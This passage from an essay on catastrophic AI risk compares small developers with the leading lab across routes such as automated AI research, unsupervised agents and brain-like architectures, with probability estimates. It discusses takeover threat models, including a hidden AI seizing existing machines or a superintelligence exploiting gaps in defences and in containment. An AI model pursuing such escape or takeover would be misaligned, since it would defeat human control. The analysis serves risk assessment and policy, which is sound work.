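The leader could probably contain an ordinary language model more easily, because it would have built a stronger one earlier and had time to fix the weaknesses such models exploit. If it stopped 90% of catastrophes from the far-behind developer's established approach, that risk would fall from 0.02% to 0.002%. The unproven method would then be 300 times as dangerous as the established one, instead of 60 times. Containment lowers the risk of both routes but may widen the relative difference between them.

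Participants in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario disagreed about how well containment would work. One argued that a secret AI would need robots, factories and many more chips before it could defeat anyone, and that foreign governments would notice the construction and bomb it. This would not apply to an AI that could build invincible weapons without visible industry. The same participant thought a world full of chips and robots would be more vulnerable, because the AI could take over existing machines. But that world would also have strong approved AI systems to defend it.

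Another AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, has suggested that well-aligned AI systems could use up the opportunities that a dangerous one would need, for example by securing computers before it could break into them. Byrnes doubts that this would work against brain-like AI, since today's defences might stop a human-level system but still leave a superintelligence plenty of openings. If he is right about how quickly such an AI would improve, the leader would have little time to close those openings. Any defence by the leader's AI would also depend on the leader being able to control its own systems.

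### The risk added when the leader copies the method

A developer may find a promising method but lack the chips to make it dangerous. Its attempt fails, but the leader can copy the idea and run it at a much larger scale. Suppose there is a 3% chance of such a discovery, the leader copies it half the time, and the leader's version has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. That adds 0.6 percentage points, raising the risk of the original attempt from 1.2% to 1.8%. This is equivalent to setting a at about 0.6% in the formula.

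The net increase in danger is smaller if the leader would soon have found the method anyway, or would otherwise have run a similar risk with language models. The leader might even handle the method more safely than the small developer, because it can afford more testing.

If the developer publishes its discovery, others besides the leader will use it. One reader of *AI 2040* objected that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous. Nobody can recall those models from the people who have already downloaded them.

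### The four routes

The ratings below are judgments about a developer that has a small fraction of the leader's compute and starts each route from current technology.

| Route | Chance of reaching dangerous capability (p) | Danger if it does (h) | Danger if it fails (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended evolutionary search | very low | moderate for readable programs, high for evolved networks | low |
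| AI systems that do AI research | low | high | low to moderate |
| Autonomous agents with little supervision | very low | somewhat above the established approach | highest of the four |
| Opaque architectures: existing designs | very low | moderate to high | low |
| Opaque architectures: brain-like learner | unknown | probably very high | low at first |

Evolutionary search is very unlikely to succeed because starting from scratch would take far too much compute, and the known gains from using a language model to evolve code are mostly small. Its danger depends on what evolves. People can inspect an evolved program, but a search that invented its own goals and selected neural networks would be much harder to check. Failures should do little harm if the candidates run in isolation.

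Automated AI research probably has the best chance of the existing routes, since a better algorithm could multiply the value of every chip. A developer far behind still has little chance of winning that way while the leader does the same research with hundreds of times as many chips. The rating for h is high because faults could build up over many generations of AI systems, particularly if those systems also design the tests. Even a failed project could produce algorithms that others use.

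Removing supervision from agents lets them work for longer but doesn't make the underlying model more capable, so it is unlikely to lead to dangerous capability by itself. Current safety tools still work on the model, though there may be nobody using them. Most of the danger comes from what the agents do while they work. If p were 0.2%, h 25% and a 0.5%, the total risk would be about 0.55%, and failed attempts would account for about 90% of it.

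Existing opaque architectures have shown no advantage large enough to close the gap. Reasoning in vectors weakens one important safety method, but behavioural tests still work, and interpretability researchers have had some success with small models. Brain-like learners are much harder to rate because nobody has built one with general abilities. If Byrnes is right, p could be substantial even for a tiny group, and h could be higher than for any other method here. Early failures would probably be toy systems, harmless unless they helped somebody else succeed.

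A developer could also combine the routes, for instance by having unsupervised agents run an evolutionary search for a new architecture. This could give a better chance of success than any one route, but it would remove several safeguards at once.

### Three views of the main danger

Fear of small groups is older than today's language models. *Tracing the steps* cites a scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, described in 2011 as "a brain in a box in a basement". In it, an AI that starts very small rewrites its own code and outgrows the rest of the world. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether such a local takeover was likely. Yudkowsky thought real AI would probably come from a small group, while Hanson expected much wider participation.

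So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected, through many improvements and enormous investment. Byrnes still holds a version of the small-group view because he thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, so their history is a poor guide. The early Yudkowsky thought the sudden rise needed an AI that improves itself, but Byrnes thinks one good learning algorithm would be enough. Yudkowsky has also argued that cooperation among the leading projects wouldn't remove the danger, since somebody else could build a lethal AI three months or two years later.

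*AI 2040* estimates that hidden projects would be too slow to matter for about a decade. Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan ranks such projects second among the risks of moving too slowly, behind the collapse of the treaty and ahead of technical progress that puts dangerous AI within reach of a university's computers. One participant in the discussion gave another reason to expect slow progress. If AI chips mostly wear out after about five years, a ten-year project would have to replace its hardware in secret. The same participant thought espionage had a better than 70% chance of exposing a covert project in a world that had dismantled its chip factories.

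On this view, the approved projects at the frontier also pose considerable danger. Kokotajlo's 15% estimate applies to a world that follows the plan, in which hidden projects are supposed to lag far behind.

Others treat the leader as the main danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race or pause. The risk of disaster depends only on how far the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level that safety methods can handle. In one case it analyses, the follower always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance above the safe level and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. A follower that stays behind adds no danger directly, but it can end the leader's pause by catching up.

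The model suits rivals that use similar methods, because they face the same safety threshold. An unproven method could have a lower threshold. Suppose the leader has a capability of 10 and safety methods that work up to 8, while the follower has a capability of 6 and a new method that no one can use safely above 2. The follower is weaker but exceeds its threshold by 4 points, compared with 2 for the leader.

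Slowing the leaders would make the world safer, but small projects would then account for a larger share of the remaining risk. In Gan's model, three racing companies have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 4.1% if they all keep to a common, slower pace. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit the pace of development. If the leaders' risk were 75%, a far-behind developer with a 1.2% risk of its own would raise the total by only 0.3 percentage points. If the leaders cut their risk to 4.1%, the same developer would add about 1.15 points, more than a fifth of the total.

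Rendall and colleagues agree with parts of each view. They see a race between the United States and China as the main danger, worry that the least cautious developer will decide the outcome, and expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

The disagreement is mostly about how much compute a dangerous AI needs. If it needs a large share of the leader's chips, developers far behind have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, and the leader is the main danger. If 20,000 groups had enough compute, a one-in-a-million chance of each causing a catastrophe would be enough for their combined risk to match the leader's 2%. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* said an important crux was whether a small laboratory could find such a low-compute method. The main danger may also change as algorithms improve, from the leader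 now to covert projects in ten years and small groups later still.
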